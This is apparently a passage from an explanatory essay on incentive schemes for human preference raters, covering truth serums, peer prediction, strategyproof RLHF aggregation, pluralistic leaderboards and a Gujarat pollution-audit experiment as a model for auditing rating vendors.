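Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed a payment for questions with no correct answer. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how other people will answer. The score is high for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

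score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

This can make honesty pay even for someone who expects to be in the minority, because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose raters who prefer the warm answer to the panicking presenter expect 20% of people to prefer the blunt one, while those who prefer the blunt one expect 30%. If everyone knows this and expects others to be honest, the formula gives these expected scores:

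| The rater prefers | Expected score for answering "warm" | Expected score for answering "blunt" |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | +0.03 | −0.08 |
| Blunt | −0.09 | +0.28 |

Both groups expect to earn more by telling the truth. Under simple agreement pay, the second group would have answered "warm".

Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the method's guarantee holds only when many people answer each question. Most preference datasets have one rater per pair. A later version works with small groups, but everyone can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer. Lehmann (2024) reviewed truth serums and related methods and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

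*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same idea to combine votes. Its rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. One test question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also expected many others to get it wrong, according to PsyPost.

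Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and predict that 80% will say yes, while the other 35 say no and predict that 75% will say yes. On average, people predict about 78% yes and 22% no. The rule correctly selects no because 35% say no, which is more than predicted. MIT reports that in the researchers' tests, the rule made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

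The rule could help when a few raters recognize a medical error that most people miss. It makes less sense for questions of taste. If 30% of raters prefer the blunt answer and raters predict, on average, that 23% will, as in the earlier example, the rule selects the blunt answer even though 70% prefer the warm one. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for panel decisions on artistic merit, but this assumes that some judges see merit others miss.

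### What workers did under peer prediction

In theory, honesty is an equilibrium under all these peer-based payments, but raters may settle on a different one. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014), using 861 games with 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers. Each game had three or four players and lasted 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, every player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from the same imaginary house, reported which one they had, then saw a summary of the group's reports. Players' bonuses depended on how their reports compared with the others'.

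The researchers used a peer prediction rule by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings, which makes honesty an equilibrium but doesn't subtract agreement that comes from habit. In the first version, honest players could expect about $0.91 a round, but players in a group that always reported M&M's each earned $1.50. By the end, about 46% of groups were doing that, and only 5% had settled on honesty. When the researchers made both candies pay equally, 36% of groups settled on reporting gummy bears, the slightly more common candy.

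They then changed the payments so that players in a group that reported the same candy every time earned only $0.15 each, compared with an expected $0.50 for honesty. This stopped nearly all groups from settling on one candy, but no group settled on honesty. About 16% of individual players were honest throughout.

When workers played alone for a fixed $0.90 a round, two thirds reported honestly in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty is as easy as lying. But rating chatbot answers takes effort, and a fixed payment gives raters no reason to make that effort. The experiment's instructions also made clear that misreporting was acceptable, and players stayed in the same small group. Raters whose anonymous partners changed with every item would find it harder to coordinate, though they could still learn to follow a shared clue such as answer length.

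Some researchers have designed payments specifically for RLHF. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites several of these designs. Many are based on auctions in which participants pay for the effect their reports have on others. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues consider such payments often impractical and change how the votes are combined instead.

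### Raters who want to influence the model

Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters who care about how the finished model behaves. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report.

One of their examples, retold here with chatbot answers, shows how a rater can manipulate an ordinary method. The first rater values only warmth and the second only practical advice. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of warmth and no advice. A is worth 0.5 to each rater, or 1 in total, and B is worth 0.75 in total, all of it to the first rater. A method that maximizes the total therefore chooses A.

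Suppose the first rater pretends to dislike advice as much as they like warmth. A now appears to be worth 0 to them and 0.5 to the second rater, so its total drops to 0.5. B's total is still 0.75, so the method chooses B. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater gets nothing.

The researchers prove that any method that completely rules out such manipulation (a strategyproof method) can, in the worst case, produce a model with only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is a tenth. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. In the form they use, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always pick one fixed voter's favorite or choose between two fixed options. The first kind of rule can go against what everyone else wants, and the second can exclude every option people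 like.

Their compromise is to estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then take each feature's median across raters. If five raters give warmth values of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the mean and median are both 1. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 13, the mean rises to 3 but the median stays at 1. Because these estimates can be wrong, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favorable plausible values.

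Leaving aside constants and how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, the theory gives these limits:

gain from lying ≤ √(d/n)

loss of average benefit ≤ √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves the possible gain from lying. More raters reduce the first part of the loss but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each one has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, so the total number of labels rises eightfold.

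These results are theoretical. They assume that a known list of features determines what people want and that training can adjust each feature independently. The median also has to approach the mean as the group grows, which it may not do if a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. The method could be useful when citizens or activists have a stake in how a chatbot discusses politics. It doesn't address contractors who want to finish quickly, because it doesn't account for effort.

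### A leaderboard for people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula can also hide disagreement even when everyone answers honestly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. Sixty percent of users rank them A, B, C, D, E, F from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The formula puts A, B and C on top, so someone from the smaller group who tries only the top three will dislike all of them.

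The researchers also construct a second group of users whose votes give the same totals for every pair of models, but everyone in this group has A, B or C as their favorite. The usual ranking works well for this group. Any formula that uses only the totals gives the same result for both groups, so the platform has to collect several comparisons from the same person to distinguish them.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A list of the top k models fails if more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the example, the list of A, B and C fails because 40% of users prefer F to all three, which is more than the third allowed. Replacing C with F solves the problem. Their method builds a ranking by repeatedly looking for models that suit users dissatisfied with the earlier choices.

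They tested it in a simulation based on Arena votes, with 20 models and groups of users who asked different kinds of questions. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five when users within each group mostly agreed. Both versions of the new method passed at every list length.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. When the method chooses a list of k models, it caps the dissatisfied share at slightly more than 16/k, which is over 100% for any list of 16 or fewer models. For full rankings, the cap is at least four times looser. The simulation therefore supports the method better than the proof does, although real users may not fall into groups as neat as the simulated ones.

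The method might also reduce the advantage of entering near-identical models, because a copy appeals to people who already have a model they like. Haghtalab and colleagues don't test this. The method would give the leaderboard's operator more control, since the operator would have to choose each user's next comparison based on earlier votes.

### What honest raters can't prevent

All these methods assume that the aggregator wants an honest result. None stops it from choosing the raters, rule or filter to suit its own interests. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, assume that the raters represent the population whose preferences matter, but the aggregator decides whom to recruit.

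The choice of rule can matter just as much. In the presentation example, the same honest votes produce the warm answer under majority vote and the blunt one under the surprisingly popular rule. An aggregator that saw both results before choosing a rule could publish whichever one its client preferred.

Even double or nothing can bias the results if the aggregator writes a gold answer for a matter of taste. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer warmth and 30 prefer bluntness, but they have learned that the gold questions reward bluntness. If 50 of the 70 who prefer warmth choose "I'm not sure" to protect their pay, bluntness wins by 30 votes to 20, although nobody gave a false preference.

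Vendors may also be reluctant to use a rule that makes their data look worse. A vendor that switched from paying for agreement to using peer prediction would have to explain to its client why agreement had fallen.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform aimed at the organizations that report results. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who visited three times a year. A typical audit cost the plant about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

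Rules against cheating already limited auditors to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the regulator to withdraw the license of any auditor who filed false reports, but they did not change who paid the auditor.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
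2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a few weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

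The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of all readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

The experiment doesn't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced all but the accuracy bonus at the same time. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for instance, a plant could bribe an auditor however high the official fee was, and if plants chose their auditors, an auditor could still get work by being known as lenient.

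The earlier model of a biased aggregator, in which the vendor did best by adding 4 points, gives a similar result. If random assignment and fixed pay cut the vendor's gain from $20,000 to $5,000 a point, and repeat checks raised the chance of discovery from one in four to one in two, the vendor would do best by adding only half a point. The lower gain alone would reduce the bias to 1 point, and the repeat checks alone would reduce it to 2.

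### Applying the reform to preference data

Assigning vendors at random makes most sense when people outside the lab rely on the result. A lab buying training data for its own use can reasonably choose its vendor. But if it plans to announce that people prefer its new model, an independent body could randomly assign the comparison to one of several qualified vendors. The vendor would then have less reason to please the lab in the hope of being chosen again.

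A common fund would be easiest to apply to leaderboards. Each lab could pay a fixed yearly fee, regardless of its rank or how many models it tested. This would remove Arena's financial reason to encourage private testing. But Arena would have to give up a fast-growing source of income, and labs might not contribute voluntarily. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money themselves.

Repeat ratings are more practical because a lab can order them without anyone else's cooperation. Suppose a vendor delivers 5,000 comparisons in which 60% favor the new model. The lab sends a random 1,000 of them to raters recruited by another company, who favor the new model in 54%. The margin of error on the second figure is about 3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The lab needs only the totals, so the check works even when individual raters disagree. If both companies charge the same price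 per label, the check would add a fifth to the cost.

The gap between the two groups' ratings wouldn't show which group was closer to what people believe. Pollution has a true level that an engineer can measure again, but a second group of raters may have its own biases. If both groups follow the same instructions, the instructions may also distort their ratings in the same way, so the lab could have half of the second group rate without the instructions.

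The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy. If a lab paid its vendor to match the second group, the vendor would have a reason to predict that group's choices. The lab would then be paying for agreement between companies instead of between individuals. Keeping the repeated items secret wouldn't solve this, because the vendor could learn the other company's habits. Investigating large gaps between the two groups would be safer than basing pay on them.

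An audit also needs someone who will act on the findings. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity, which gave the plants a reason to clean up once the reports became more accurate. A lab can cancel a vendor's contract, but it has little reason to do so when the bias favors its own model.

### Publishing votes and instructions

Outsiders could do some of this checking if aggregators published the individual votes. They could calculate the result under several rules and see whether the winner changed. The release would have to include the votes that a filter removed, and an anonymous code for each rater so that researchers could see whether a few people had produced most of the labels. The codes also matter because, as Haghtalab and colleagues' example shows, researchers can't detect a large group with opposite tastes from totals alone. Prompts can contain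 private information, so a platform might have to give researchers controlled access instead of publishing everything.

Published votes are hard to interpret without the instructions raters received. A useful disclosure would include every version of the instructions, how raters earned their pay, how long they had and how the aggregator selected them. It would also give the agreement rate before and after filtering.

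OpenAI published parts of this for InstructGPT, as Nvidia's researchers did for HelpSteer2-Preference. Publishing instructions also lets people who want to manipulate the ratings read them. A company could reduce that risk by keeping its gold questions secret and releasing the instructions after the project ends. It could also commit to its filter and voting rule before collecting any labels, so that it couldn't choose them after seeing the results.
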